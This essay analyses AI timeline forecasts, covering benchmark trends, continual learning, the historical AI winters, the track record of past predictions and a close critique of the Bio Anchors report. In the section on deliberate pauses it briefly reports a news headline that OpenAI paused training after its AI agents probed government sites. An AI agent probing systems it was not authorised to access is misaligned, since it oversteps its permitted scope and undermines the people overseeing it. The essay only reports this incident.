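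The later versions stayed difficult for models for less time. ARC-AGI-2, a harder set of puzzles, appeared in March 2025, when models scored in the low single digits, and GPT-5.2 Pro reached 54% that December. ARC-AGI-3, from March 2026, places the player in an unfamiliar game without instructions. People can solve all of its environments, but the best model at its release scored 0.5%. By September, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with the foundation's standard software, as the foundation reports in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (2026). It scored 99.9% with software that included OpenAI's own tools for managing what the model keeps in view. Engineers could therefore supply some of what the model lacked through the software around it, without a new paradigm.

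Research mathematics followed a similar course. The best score on Tier 4 of FrontierMath, Epoch AI's set of research-level problems, was about 5% in July 2025. QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026) reports that Astra scored 97.6% in September 2026 and then solved the last problem that no AI had solved. Epoch AI corrected and shortened the set between the two scores, so they are not strictly comparable, but corrections can't explain most of the rise. In October OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts by an unreleased model. Karpathy expects mathematicians to spend a while reading them, and OpenAI says that those without computer-checked proofs may contain errors.

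Many sceptics also doubted that AI could keep working on a long task. One wrote in 2025 that competent independent action would raise his probability of short timelines above 75%, and another participant asked whether a week-long software project would count. METR measures how long a task a model can complete half the time, based on how long the task takes a skilled person. The figure was 3.5 minutes for GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023. By May 2026 it was at least 16 hours for an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, according to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (2026). METR warns that its tasks can't reliably measure anything longer. Sixteen hours is about two working days, so this measure doesn't yet show that AI can complete a week-long project.

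Continual learning is the strongest candidate for something essential that current AI lacks. Developers normally fix a model's internal weights before releasing it, so it can take notes but doesn't learn from its work as an employee does. On Astral Codex Ten, readers of Alexander's post debated whether this limit is fundamental. Byrnes believes that further training can't turn a model that learned by imitation into a real continual learner. One commenter replied that the obstacle is mostly commercial, because companies replace their models every few months and a customer whose copy had learned on the job would have to start again after each upgrade.

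Another commenter thought that a poor version of continual learning would be almost useless. An assistant that learned 100 times more slowly than a person would need 500 to 1,000 demonstrations of a task instead of five or ten, and about 200 corrections before it changed a habit. If the commenter is right, gradual improvements in continual learning may have little visible effect until systems learn nearly as efficiently as people. The present lack of visible progress would then be weak evidence about how far away that point is.

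### Failed presumption or inadequate tests

One explanation of this record is that people keep wrongly presuming AI is missing an essential ingredient. Critics name an ability that AI lacks, and after a while a new model acquires it. Benjamin Todd, co-founder of the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, finds the same bias among forecasters in general. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026), he concludes that superforecasters, AI experts and he himself all expected less progress over the previous 18 months than there was.

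The other explanation is that the tests never measured what was missing. Benson-Tilsen argues that when a person writes correct sentences about a branch of mathematics, we can infer that they have an intuitive grasp of its objects and could recognise them in a new setting. He thinks this inference fails for language models, because developers optimise them for tasks that are short, easy to score and rich in examples, while the best signs of understanding come from tasks with the opposite traits. When a model passes a test, we should conclude partly that it is more intelligent than we thought and partly that the test required less intelligence than we thought. Brown University's *In lecture at Brown, Yann LeCun discusses a new approach to AI* (2026) reports LeCun saying that systems skilled with language "fool us into thinking they are smart".

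Some evidence outside the benchmarks supports this second explanation. If the tests were too tidy, we would expect the gap Naam describes between benchmark-based estimates and the work that AI reliably completes inside OpenAI. Karpathy also says that most professionals still see only a modest benefit from AI, but he attributes much of this to limited access to the strongest systems. If he is right, the modest benefit is weak evidence about what those systems lack.

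The problem with blaming the tests is that a sceptic can do it after every result, as Demski suspected Benson-Tilsen of doing when they argued about creativity. A sceptic can avoid this by naming a checkable missing ability in advance, as LeCun did in Seoul on 12 October 2026. According to IT之家's *AI教父”杨立昆：下一代AI须理解现实世界* (2026), he said that nobody has built a robot that can do a task without any training, or a car that can drive itself in all conditions, although a teenager learns to drive in a few hours. He accepts that language models do well at programming and mathematics, where sequences are predictable. Recent scores in those fields therefore don't refute him, but a general-purpose robot built on a language model would.

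The record counts most against the claim that finding a missing ingredient will take decades. ARC-AGI-1 exposed a real gap, and researchers closed it in a few years. But critics tend to build tests for abilities that someone can define and score, and those are also the abilities that developers can most easily train. Nobody has a good test for whatever is still missing, perhaps because it is hard to define and score, and that may also make it harder to find. The results are a good reason to lower one's estimate of how many advances remain, but they don't show that the number is zero or one.

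Even a real gap would delay only the milestones that depend on it. Benson-Tilsen's median of 2075 is for AGI in his own sense, and he says a narrower system could transform the world earlier, for example by finding ways to build materials atom by atom. A commenter on Alexander's Astral Codex Ten post argued that a system that needs human supervision to learn new tasks might automate 90% of intellectual work and still be unable to improve itself without help. On that view, a world without continual learning could see economic upheaval within ten years but no superintelligence for decades. Anyone who predicts that transformative AI will come late because "AI can't learn on the job" therefore needs to explain why the upheaval would also come late.

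## What past AI winters say about the next decade

A forecaster who thinks current AI lacks nothing essential may still expect a long timeline, because funding for AI has collapsed before. People draw two conclusions from the AI winters: that progress will stall again, and that AI forecasters are habitually too optimistic. Either could be true without the other, since investors can abandon a field even when its researchers make cautious predictions, and researchers can keep making rash ones while funding continues.

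### The two winters

Most accounts date the first winter from about 1974 to 1980. Governments paid for much of AI research, and they had begun to lose patience in the 1960s. In 1966, a committee advising the US government found that machine translation was slower, less accurate and more expensive than human translation, and funding for it ended after about $20 million had been spent. In 1969, Congress told DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, to fund projects with a military use instead of open-ended research.

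In 1973, the mathematician James Lighthill argued in a report for Britain's Science Research Council that many of AI's most successful methods worked only on toy problems, because the number of possibilities a program has to search grows explosively with the size of the problem. The British government then ended its support for AI research at all but two or three universities. In 1974, DARPA cancelled a contract worth $3 million a year at Carnegie Mellon University. DARPA had hoped for a system that would obey a pilot's spoken commands, but the researchers' system understood speech only if the words came in a particular order.

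The historian Thomas Haigh argues that the first AI winter never happened. Membership of SIGART, the main professional group for AI, rose from 1,241 in 1973 to 3,500 in 1978, or about 23% a year. That is twice the growth rate that Davidson assumed for AI research in recent decades. Funding cuts hit a few large laboratories while the field as a whole was spreading. A forecaster who counts research effort instead of grants would hardly see a stall in the 1970s.

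The second winter followed a commercial boom in expert systems, programs that apply rules collected from human specialists. By 1986, one such system was saving the computer maker DEC an estimated $40 million a year, and the AI industry grew from a few million dollars in 1980 to billions in 1988. Many companies ran these systems on Lisp machines, expensive computers built for the programming language Lisp. In 1987, cheaper general-purpose workstations became good enough to replace them, and the half-billion-dollar market for Lisp machines collapsed within a year.

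Expert systems soon disappointed their buyers too. They were expensive to update, couldn't learn, and made absurd mistakes when given unusual inputs. DARPA cut its AI spending deeply, and Japan's $850 million Fifth Generation project ended in 1992 without building the conversing, reasoning machines it had promised. Haigh calls this period the real AI winter, and some accounts date its end to about 2000.

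### Whether forecasters are habitually too optimistic

In an Open Philanthropy review of past AI forecasts, Muehlhauser (2016) concluded that excitement about human-level AI peaked between 1956 and 1973. The boom of the 1980s was mostly about selling expert systems. Researchers who remembered the earlier disappointment already warned against hype, and some of them introduced the term "AI winter" at a conference panel in 1984, three years before the crash. The forecast collection he used contains only three individual predictions of human-level AI published between 1971 and 1992. The second winter therefore shows that companies overestimated a product, but it provides little evidence about people who forecast AGI.

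*How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To* (Armstrong and Sotala, 2012) is the best-known study of the predictions themselves. Armstrong and Sotala found 95 predictions that gave a date for human-level AI in a database of 257 predictions about AI, and reduced each to a single year. Of the 62 expert predictions, 21 put human-level AI 16 to 25 years away, as did 13 of the 33 non-expert ones. The 15 predictions that had already failed showed a similar pattern. They concluded that experts did no better than anyone else, and that forecasters should greatly increase their uncertainty.

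Armstrong and Sotala (2012) compared experts with non-experts using a spreadsheet column they had misread. Grace (2016) showed this in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, and they agreed. The column recorded whether a prediction rested on expert authority, not whether an expert had made it, so some people appeared in both groups. Armstrong then regrouped the predictions by the forecaster's field. AGI researchers put AI 10 to 25 years away in 54% of their predictions, compared with 27% for other AI researchers and 47% for futurists. The groups do differ, although the data are sparse.

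The comparison with failed predictions also has a problem, which AI Impacts' *Similarity Between Historical and Contemporary AI Predictions* explains. Suppose that in 1990, 2000 and 2010 people divided their predictions equally between 10, 20 and 30 years ahead. By 2012, two sets of 10-year predictions and one set of 20-year predictions would have failed, and no 30-year predictions would have come due. Failed predictions should therefore look shorter than the rest even if opinion never changes. If they look the same, as Armstrong and Sotala found, opinion has probably changed, so the resemblance is poor evidence that recent forecasters are repeating old errors.

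Comparing old and new predictions directly avoids this problem. For its *MIRI AI Predictions Dataset*, AI Impacts removed duplicates, survey summaries and biased entries from the collection and added a few missing predictions, leaving 65. Predictions made before and after 2000 put AI a similar number of years away. This could mean that forecasters ignore new information, but a forecaster who gives AI a constant yearly chance of arriving would also have a median that stays the same number of years away.

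The evidence of early optimism is stronger but comes from very few people. All six pre-1980 predictions in the dataset were shorter than the overall median of 30 years, which would happen by chance less than 2% of the time. In a 1972 survey of more than 60 computer scientists, however, about 27% expected human-level AI within 20 years, 32% in 20 to 50 years, and 42% in more than 50. A majority expected it by 2022, which was too early, but respondents as a group were much more cautious than the famous optimists. Muehlhauser adds that later writers exaggerate even those optimists' claims, and that Marvin Minsky denied making the best-known forecast attributed to him.

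Muehlhauser also warns against drawing firm conclusions from the collection, because about 70% of the 65 forecasts came from three groups: the earliest AI scientists (5), a close circle of futurists from the 1990s (18), and people one interviewer questioned in 2011–2012 (23). More recent errors include underestimates of progress as well as overestimates. Levermore (2023) checked a 2016 survey of AI researchers and judged that AI had progressed faster than they expected in writing text and code, but more slowly in games and robotics.

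The most usable correction comes from AI Impacts, which found that surveys give dates about a decade later than public statements by similar people. If the yearly chance of arrival is constant, moving a published prediction's median from 12 years away to 22 lowers the probability of arrival within ten years from 44% to 27%. Ord's pool already includes large surveys, so applying the full correction to his forecast would count part of it twice.

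### Whether two winters predict a third

Two AI winters began in the 70 years since the Dartmouth workshop, or one every 35 years. At that rate, the chance that another begins in the next ten years is about 25%. If Haigh is right that only the second was a real winter, the chance drops to 13%. This method is a weak guide because reclassifying one event roughly halves the estimate.

Even a 25% chance of an AI winter wouldn't justify confidence in long timelines. Suppose a forecaster starts with Ord's 40% near-term probability of transformative AI and assumes that any winter would begin immediately and rule it out for the whole decade. The 25% chance of a winter would lower the forecast from 40% to 30%. To reach 1% this way, the forecaster would have to be 97.5% sure that such a winter was coming.

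The source of the money has also changed. In the 1970s a few officials could cut most AI research, whereas today companies pay for most of the leading work. Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, Meta, and Amazon capex spending to hit $725 billion in 2026, up 77%...* (2026) reports that those four companies plan to spend $725 billion on capital projects this year. That total comes from announced plans, not audited figures, and not all of it is for AI. Still, companies spent only a little over $1 billion on AI in 1985, a hundredfold difference even after inflation.

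Today's AI companies also have far larger revenues. Axios's *OpenAI's annual recurring revenue nears $70B* (2026) relies on unnamed sources, and Reuters' *Anthropic revenue run rate tops $65 billion, source says* (2026) relies on just one. Neither figure is audited, and both extrapolate recent sales to a full year. Together they come to less than a fifth of the planned capital spending. The comparison is rough, because data centres last several years and serve other customers, but it shows how much future growth investors are counting on.

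These differences are less reassuring than they seem. Expert systems also earned money, at least for their best customers, yet private buyers abandoned Lisp machines within a year. Texas Instruments and Xerox had other profitable businesses when the market collapsed, but they still left the field. Google's large profits from other businesses would help it survive a crash, but it could still stop building data centres.

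The two winters also had different causes. Lighthill complained that AI methods failed on larger problems. The Lisp machine makers failed because other computers had become cheaper, which helped anyone running AI programs. If a third winter came because language models had stopped improving, the underlying cause would be a missing ingredient, and a forecaster who had already allowed for that shouldn't push the predicted date later again because of the winter.

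### How many years a stall would cost

AI progress could well slow even if nothing essential is missing. Investors may lose confidence before revenue catches up with spending. Chips or electricity may run short, and a war over Taiwan could destroy or cut off much of existing chip production. Governments or companies may also decide to slow down.

In one online discussion, a defender of short timelines guessed that a collapse in investment would delay AI progress by only a year or two, because Google would hire its bankrupt rivals' researchers and buy their data centres cheaply. If the lead passed to China instead, the delay might be two or three years. The defender admitted to not having thought about it much. Another participant objected that investment in chip factories would also stop, so the amount of computing power added each year would stop growing.

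The length of the delay depends mostly on whether fast growth resumes after the slump. Suppose that during a slump computing capacity for AI grows by only 33% a year, Davidson's rate for falling chip prices, instead of doubling every seven months. Each year of slump then brings about a quarter of a normal year's growth, a delay of about nine months. The last two rows of the table assume that AI needs 1,000 times today's computing power, which would take 5.8 years to reach at the recent pace.

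| Kind of stall | Assumption | Delay |
|---|---|---|
| Slump as long as the first winter | 33% growth for 6 years, then the recent pace | 4.6 years |
| Slump as long as the second winter | 33% growth for 13 years, then the recent pace | 10 years |
| Chip or power shortage | Capacity doubles every 14 months instead of 7 | 6 years |
| Permanent end to spending growth | 33% growth from now on | 18 years |

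If spending also fell by 90% and then recovered at the old pace, the slumps would add about two more years of delay. The estimates treat computing power as the only input, so they would overstate the delay if researchers kept finding better methods during the slumps. Researchers did so during the earlier winters. Work on neural networks continued through the lean 1970s and revived in the mid-1980s.

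A slump as long as the second winter would move Ord's median from 2038 to about 2048. Benson-Tilsen's forecast of 2075 is 27 years later still, so it also depends on his claim that AI is missing necessary ideas. Only a permanent slowdown comes close to justifying a wait of several decades, and it wouldn't be an AI winter in the historical sense, because funding could stay at a record level without growing.

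Deliberate pauses have so far been much shorter than AI winters. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes a two-week pause in some training in August and a hold on its largest planned run that was lifted on 28 August. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes a pause of several weeks in its riskier training environments. Even a month-long pause every year would add up to less than a year over a decade. But OpenAI set no end date for the wider pause it announced in September. According to the Associated Press's *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites...* (2026), OpenAI would resume training only when confident that it had additional safeguards.

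A pause by one company also leaves its competitors free to continue. A long delay would require agreement among companies or governments, and we can't judge how likely that is from past AI winters. Someone whose long forecast depends on a ten-year ban should say so, as the AI Futures Project now says that its dates assume no deliberate slowdown.

### Who has to justify a break in the trend

People who expect AI progress to stall and people who extrapolate current trends often each think the other side should supply the evidence. In one online exchange, a participant imagined someone in 1995 predicting that Moore's law would continue, with the number of transistors on a chip doubling about every two years. The participant thought the burden of proof lay more with anyone who expected the trend to break, though this wasn't totally clear.

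Knowing that a trend must end isn't enough to predict when it will end, so a sceptic needs to show that the limit is close. One sceptic argued that Moore's law can't continue past its physical limit, because transistors can't shrink below the size of atoms. But in 1995 that limit was still far off, and someone who used it to predict a break within five years would have been wrong. Ord and Demski try to show that a limit is close for AI by arguing that spending can't keep growing at its recent pace.

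The sceptic then argued that both of them should have had broad timelines ten or twenty years ago, so anyone whose median is now under ten years must have changed their mind a great deal. Suppose that five years ago a forecaster put 80% on AGI being more than 15 years away, and now puts 50% on its arrival within ten. That 80% covered dates that are still more than ten years away, which left at most 20% for earlier ones. For the two ranges to be equally likely now, evidence must have ruled out possibilities that held at least 60 of the original 80 points.

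This requires only evidence that is four times as likely if AGI is near as if it is far, even though the change sounds enormous. Someone who started where the sceptic did, with less than 2% on AGI within five or ten years, needs much stronger evidence. Getting from 2% to 50% requires evidence 49 times as likely if AGI is near. The sceptic had moved only to about 5%, which takes evidence about 2.6 times as likely. Two people can therefore agree on how strong the evidence is and still disagree about whether it is strong enough.

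A trend can continue without leading to AGI. Armstrong and Sotala distinguish progress by "grind", which comes from money and hard work and is fairly predictable, from progress that needs new insights. Moore's law is their main example of grind. On that view, a sceptic who predicts that computing power will stop growing has to explain why, but a forecaster who infers AGI from that growth has to show that AGI needs no new insights.

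Giving each possibility equal odds still requires a choice about how to divide the possibilities. In the discussion about a collapse in investment, the defender of short timelines suggested giving equal chances to progress slower than the trend, on trend, and faster than the trend, which would put about 66% on AGI in the next five to ten years. Someone who claimed the same ignorance but distinguished only between the trend continuing and breaking would get 50%. Both numbers also assume that AGI arrives in that period if the trend continues.

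The participants in the Moore's law exchange got stuck on that assumption. The defender said that AI agents could already do almost all human mental work, weighted by the time people spend on it, or were a few doublings of METR's task lengths away from doing so. The sceptic asked why those results implied that researchers already had the ideas needed to automate scientific discovery.

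## Which hidden assumptions have proved wrong so far

Disputes about whether a trend will break are hard to settle in advance, but a few older forecasts can now be checked against several years of evidence. The best documented is the 2020 Open Philanthropy report that Yudkowsky criticized in his dialogues. Ajeya Cotra estimated in it when developers could afford to train a transformative AI, with a median of about 2050. Some critics called that date too early and others too late, and researchers have since measured several of the quantities she had to guess.

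### How Bio Anchors arrived at 2050

Cotra's report, usually called Bio Anchors, concerns a single AI model that would be transformative if people ran many copies of it. She estimated how much computing power it would take to train such a model with the methods of 2020. She then estimated when a developer could afford that much.

Nobody knew the first quantity, so Cotra took the human brain as proof that general intelligence is possible and asked how much computation had gone into making one. According to a 2022 summary by Epoch AI, one of Cotra's estimates, or "anchors", is the number of operations a brain performs between birth and age 32. Another is the number performed by all nervous systems since the first neurons evolved. The other anchors start from the brain's processing speed and estimate how much data a neural network of that speed would have to learn from. Three of these differ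 in their "effective horizon", which is roughly how much experience it takes to tell whether a change has made the system better or worse.

| Anchor | Operations needed for training (median) | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| One brain from birth to age 32 | 10²⁸ | 5% |
| Neural network, horizon up to 17 minutes | 10³² | 15% |
| Network with as many adjustable parameters as the human genome has bytes | 10³³ | 10% |
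| Neural network, horizon of 17 minutes to 12 days | 3 × 10³⁴ | 30% |
| Neural network, horizon of 12 days to 32 years | 10³⁷ | 20% |
| All of evolution since the first neurons | 10⁴¹ | 10% |
| More than any of these | – | 10% |

For the second quantity, Cotra made three forecasts. The price of computing would halve every 2.5 years until it had fallen about a millionfold. Spending on the largest training run would rise quickly until 2025, then double every two years until it reached 1% of the GDP of the largest economy. Every two to three years, better algorithms would halve the computing power needed, up to a limit. Together these gave a 10% chance that a transformative model would be affordable by 2031, 50% by 2052 and about 78% by 2100. Cotra rounded the median to 2050.

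Open Philanthropy called Cotra's report informal, but Scott Alexander pointed out in *Biological Anchors* that it was 169 pages long and likely to affect millions of dollars in funding. When Cotra shared it in *Draft report on AI timelines* (2020), she described her estimates as "very much in flux" and asked readers not to circulate the main graphs widely, partly because they didn't yet represent Open Philanthropy's view.

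### Attacks from both sides

Matthew Barnett, in *A comment on Ajeya Cotra's draft report on AI timelines* (2022), called the report the most useful he had seen but thought its forecast was too early and too certain. Cotra's estimate of the computing power needed to train transformative AI spanned more than 20 orders of magnitude, but she used a single number for each growth rate, so her uncertainty about those rates did not affect the final probability curve.

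Barnett also thought her hardware forecast was too optimistic, because the price of computing had halved only about every 3.5 years in the previous decade. He saw an 80% chance that hardware would miss her milestones, and suggested similar caution about algorithmic progress, which may depend on hardware. One reader added that the cost of a leading chip factory doubles about every four years, while the world economy doubles only about every 25, so by around 2080 a new factory would cost as much as the whole world produces in a year. Another replied that each new factory also makes far more chips, which has kept the cost per chip fairly steady.

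A third reader accepted Barnett's point about uncertainty but concluded that adding uncertainty to the growth rates should have raised the probability of transformative AI by 2030, because it makes very early dates more likely as well as very late ones.

Yudkowsky thought the 2050 forecast in a 2020 report was too late. In *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines*, he notes that it fits Charles Platt's observation that people always forecast AI about thirty years ahead. In the essay's dialogue, when the Open Philanthropy character mentions the rate of algorithmic progress, the Yudkowsky character says he had been wondering which "tunable" parameter had produced the thirty years.

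He then tests that rate against the past. If better algorithms only halve the computing power needed every two to three years, methods from before 2017 should have matched GPT-2 with about twice its computing power. Methods from 2006 should have played Go at a professional level with 8 to 16 times the computing power of AlphaGo, DeepMind's 2016 program. He finds this absurd, because in 2006 researchers had barely begun to train networks with many layers, and extra computing power did little to improve the networks they had.

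### The error in algorithmic progress

Tom Davidson's 2023 successor to Bio Anchors added the possibility that AI would speed up AI research, which brought the median forward from 2053 to 2043. In 2025, John Crox compared Davidson's model with measurements by Epoch AI. He found that Cotra and Davidson had both come fairly close on spending and the price of computing, but had badly underestimated algorithmic progress. Alexander relied on Crox's comparison in his February 2026 review of the forecast, *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*

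Cotra and Davidson had expected better algorithms to make computing power about 30% more effective each year, but the measured gain was about 200%, or a tripling. Computing power itself grew about 3.6-fold a year, so effective compute, the product of the two, grew 10.7-fold a year. They had expected only 3.6-fold growth from both sources together. When Crox put the measured rates into Davidson's model, the model forecast AGI in 2030.

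Errors in growth rates compound, so a forecaster who underestimates the yearly gain from algorithms by a factor of 2.3 (3 divided by 1.3) will underestimate the total gain over ten years more than 4,000-fold. GPT-3 took about 3 × 10²³ operations to train, eleven orders of magnitude less than the anchor Cotra weighted most heavily. Closing that gap takes about 20 years at 3.6-fold growth a year, which gives 2040, but less than 11 years at 10.7-fold, which gives 2031. Cotra's own date was later than 2040 partly because she expected spending to grow more slowly after 2025.

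She also limited the total gain from algorithms, to a thousandfold for this anchor, and progress at the measured rate would have reached that limit by about 2026. Correcting the rate but keeping the limit would give 2034 instead of 2031.

Cotra took her rate mainly from OpenAI's study of image recognition, in which the computing power needed for a fixed task halved every 16 months, an efficiency gain of about 68% a year. She lowered this figure because she reasoned that large groups of researchers could optimise directly for a narrow benchmark but not for a transformative model, which might also require progress on several separate problems. She wrote that there was "massive room for judgment" and that some readers would prefer to adjust the rate upward.

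Without that adjustment, the simple calculation above would give about 2037 instead of 2040, so most of the error came from the study. Alexander explains that measured progress can differ tenfold depending on how hard the task is. Researchers had already found most of the easy improvements for an old image-recognition task, while frontier AI still had plenty of room to improve.

The same correction for faster algorithmic progress can also lower a model's estimated chance of AGI. In his 2021 priors, Davidson used the image-recognition study to estimate that about five doublings of computing power were worth one doubling of research. If algorithms triple in efficiency every year and total research still doubles about every seven years, it takes about eleven doublings of computing power instead. Extra computing power then counts for less, and his estimated chance of AGI by 2036 with a $100 million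 training run falls from 7% to about 4%.

Cotra disclosed that she had done "very little research" on the parameter that failed and had spent less time on it than on any other component of the model. Her model also assumed, less visibly, that each growth rate was a single known number. Barnett and later Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, criticised this. Hobbhahn also correctly guessed that algorithms would improve faster than she had assumed. If Cotra had given a one-in-five chance to growth rates that imply a median of about 2030, her probability for 2031 would have risen from 10% to about 18%.

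### What the critics got right

Barnett was right to object to fixed growth rates, but measurements so far suggest that his corrections would have moved the forecast date in the wrong direction. Nostalgebraist, a blogger who thought the whole model depended on Moore's law, mentioned in passing that its forecast of algorithmic progress came from one paper. Alexander concludes in his review that Nostalgebraist was wrong about Moore's law but right that a complicated model can depend on one or two guesses.

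Yudkowsky suspected the right parameter and the right direction, but it's less clear that his reason was right. He expected developers to find a different route to AGI long before 2050, and mostly suspected that a scaled-up GPT would stop improving at about the level of a future GPT-4. Alexander argues that this paradigm change hasn't happened, since the relation between computing power and ability has stayed mostly predictable. The main exception was around 2024, when developers began to let models use much more computing power for each answer.

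According to a rebuttal of Alexander's review on LessWrong, this exception is exactly what Yudkowsky predicted. The rebuttal estimates that GPT-5 took no more than about ten times as much computing power to train as GPT-4, whereas each earlier generation had taken about a hundred times as much as the last. A reader replied that letting a model compute longer soon costs more than hiring a person, so it can't replace larger training runs for long. Yudkowsky's prediction is hard to grade because he said that even a relatively small change within deep learning would upset Cotra's calculations, so almost any unexpected acceleration would count in his favour. He also gave few dates, although he had offered the economist Bryan Caplan even odds on 2030, not entirely seriously, according to Alexander's earlier post.

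The LessWrong critic also attacks the anchors. Alexander found that the highest and lowest ones roughly cancel out, and that keeping only the anchor for a brain-like network with a horizon of hours to days barely changes the date. The critic answers that two absurd estimates on opposite sides don't make the ones in the middle reliable. More than 90% of the computation in the evolution anchor comes from nematodes, and we can learn very little about how human intelligence evolved from the nervous systems of these tiny worms. Someone who included that number may have chosen the others badly too.

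Five years of growth data show how fast developers are gaining effective compute, but not how much of it AGI needs. Since AGI has not arrived, 2030 is still only the model's estimate with better inputs. Alexander notes that this date matches current opinion, but many forecasters have seen the same growth figures, so their agreement is weak confirmation. The estimate also assumes that effective compute keeps growing close to tenfold a year until then.

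### The suspicion that the date came first

A commenter on Alexander's review suggested instead that social pressure had more or less fixed the date beforehand. If Cotra had used the right rate of algorithmic progress, the commenter argued, she would have adjusted other inputs until the date looked reasonable again. The commenter attributed this to the motivated thinking that most people do most of the time, not to deception.

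The evidence was Cotra's 2022 update, which moved her median to 2040 and her probability for AI by 2036 from 15% to 35%. Opinion around her had moved in the same direction. But Cotra said most of her changes came from thinking and talking with people, not from events in the world, so the commenter saw no obvious reason for them to match that shift.

Alexander replied that only one suitable study of algorithmic progress existed when Cotra wrote, so she had little choice about the rate she used. Even if she had rounded it up instead of down, her date would have been far too late. The commenter answered that her 2022 update listed about five changes that shortened the forecast, none of which was simply faster algorithmic progress. She could therefore have reached an earlier date in 2020 by other means.

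Kokotajlo recalls replacing the inputs in Cotra's spreadsheet with his own at the time and getting a median of about 2030. He had argued in comments on her draft that the framework assumes almost nothing. For example, someone who thinks data is scarcer than computing power can still use it by entering a higher requirement. Yudkowsky later asked him why, if the same method can give 2030 or 2050, people don't admit that the intuition comes first. Kokotajlo replied that using the model had changed his intuitions, though he agreed that people tend to fit models to what they already believe.

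Several of Cotra's choices did favour a later date. She lowered the rate of algorithmic progress, limited its total effect and thought that unforeseen bottlenecks such as regulation made an early arrival less likely than the model estimated. But she also assumed that the price of computing would fall faster than it had in the previous decade, which favoured an earlier date and which Barnett criticised for that reason. That assumption is hard to explain if she was aiming for a comfortably distant date. The commenter conceded that the suspicion is difficult to falsify, and it would fit almost any honest mistake that made the forecast too late.

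### Dates that came too early

Moravec's forecast of human-level AI in about 2010 failed, although supercomputers reached his target speed two years early. In Yudkowsky's dialogue, the Moravec character says that even two tenfold errors in the same direction would delay the date by only about seven years. That allows only for errors in the estimate of the brain's speed, but Moravec also assumed that people would know how to turn that much computing power into intelligence. In 1988 programmers mostly wrote a program and ran it. Training that takes millions of times more computation than running the program became normal only with deep learning.

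Yudkowsky made a similar mistake when he was young. In 1999 he wrote that the most realistic date for an AI that improves itself to superintelligence was 2020, and that a war fought with nanotechnology would come before 2015. He objects to people who treat their own youthful errors as proof that nobody else can do better. The science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge was more careful. He wrote in 1993 that he would be surprised if superhuman intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030, and this forecast has not yet been proved wrong.

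*AI 2027* is a more recent case. When the AI Futures Project graded the scenario's predictions for 2025, it found that the quantities it could measure had moved at roughly two thirds of the predicted pace. At that rate, an event set two years into the scenario would happen after three. One of the forecasters moved his median for expert-level AI from 2031 to 2033 between April and July 2025, after the team corrected errors in its model. But the group moved its dates earlier again in 2026, so the slow pace in 2025 was a poor guide to the following year.

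Metaculus forecasters have also postponed their date for "weakly general AI". In 2023 they expected it in about 2026, and by July 2026 they expected it in August 2028. The question requires a single system to pass a fixed set of tests, so the date can slip even while AI improves quickly at most other things.

### Dates that now look too late

Around 2020, the Metaculus community put general AI roughly 50 years away. It now expects the "first general AI system" in October 2032. Todd compared predictions with 18 months of progress and found that recent forecasts of specific results had also been too low.

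Forecasters who already expected fast progress have been surprised too. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* (2026) describes how one forecaster at this AI safety organisation almost doubled their probability of fully automated AI research by the end of 2028, from about 15% to just under 30%, mainly because AI had become much better at large programming tasks whose results are easy to check. The forecaster called these guesses "pretty reflectively unstable". The change requires only evidence that is about 2.3 times as likely if full automation arrives by the end of 2028 as if it doesn't.

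Some of these errors are more certain than others. Moravec was wrong because his date passed without AGI. Cotra's 2050 and Metaculus's old dates look too late only in comparison with newer forecasts, which may also be wrong. Until AGI arrives, the passage of time can only show that a forecast was too early. Forecasts of benchmark scores or growth rates for a given year can turn out too low or too high, so they are better evidence about bias. Several of those have recently been too low, although *AI 2027*'s were too high.

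### Which kind of assumption failed

Moravec and Cotra were both fairly accurate about hardware. Moravec was off by two years on supercomputers, and Cotra's estimates of spending and prices were close for the first five years. Both misjudged how much useful ability people could get from a given amount of computing power. Moravec's date was too early because he left out how much people still had to learn about building AI, while Cotra's looks too late because she assumed they would learn more slowly than they did. The same kind of mistake can push a forecast either way, so we can't tell from either case in which direction to correct today's forecasts.

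Hardware prices are easy to graph, but the rate of algorithmic progress depends on which task one measures. Forecasters risk spending the most effort on the quantities they can measure best. Cotra spent most of her time on how much computing power training would take, but Alexander found that most of the choices there hardly changed the forecast.

Her case also shows that an assumption can make a forecast wrong even when the forecaster declares it. She stated her weakest number, explained her adjustment and gave readers a spreadsheet where they could change it, yet people still mostly quoted the median. Because she had disclosed the assumption, the error was easy to find and correct, and Crox could replace a few rates and rerun the model. Nobody can do that for the Metaculus date of 2020, which combined many people's guesses without recording their premises.

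We can't use the known failures to estimate how often hidden assumptions fail, because they include too many declared assumptions and too few hidden ones. Bio Anchors gets most of the attention because Cotra published her inputs and an influential funder had paid for the work. Forecasters who never stated their assumptions may have made worse mistakes, but nobody can identify them. There are also only two detailed cases, and people picked them because they were famous and looked wrong. Yudkowsky similarly argued that somebody in 2040 will no doubt claim everything happened on trend since 2020, but that we can't know in advance which trend they will pick.

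## How much each forecast changes when its hidden choices change

Crox moved the date in Davidson's model from 2043 to 2030 by correcting a few growth rates. People on both sides of the debate treat such shifts as a sign that one side has hidden something. A third view is that every timeline forecast, short or long, depends on how the forecaster frames the question, so none is neutral. If that is right, we need to know how far each choice moves the date and whether some framings deserve more trust than others.

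### Why no theory of probability removes the choice

A fifty-year-old man who smokes and runs marathons belongs to the classes of smokers, runners and people who do both. Death rates differ between these classes, so his chance of reaching seventy depends on which class we use. This is the reference class problem. Philosophers usually raise it against frequentists, who define a probability as how often something happens in a class of cases. Hájek (2007) argues in *The reference class problem is your problem too* that the other main theories of probability have versions of it.

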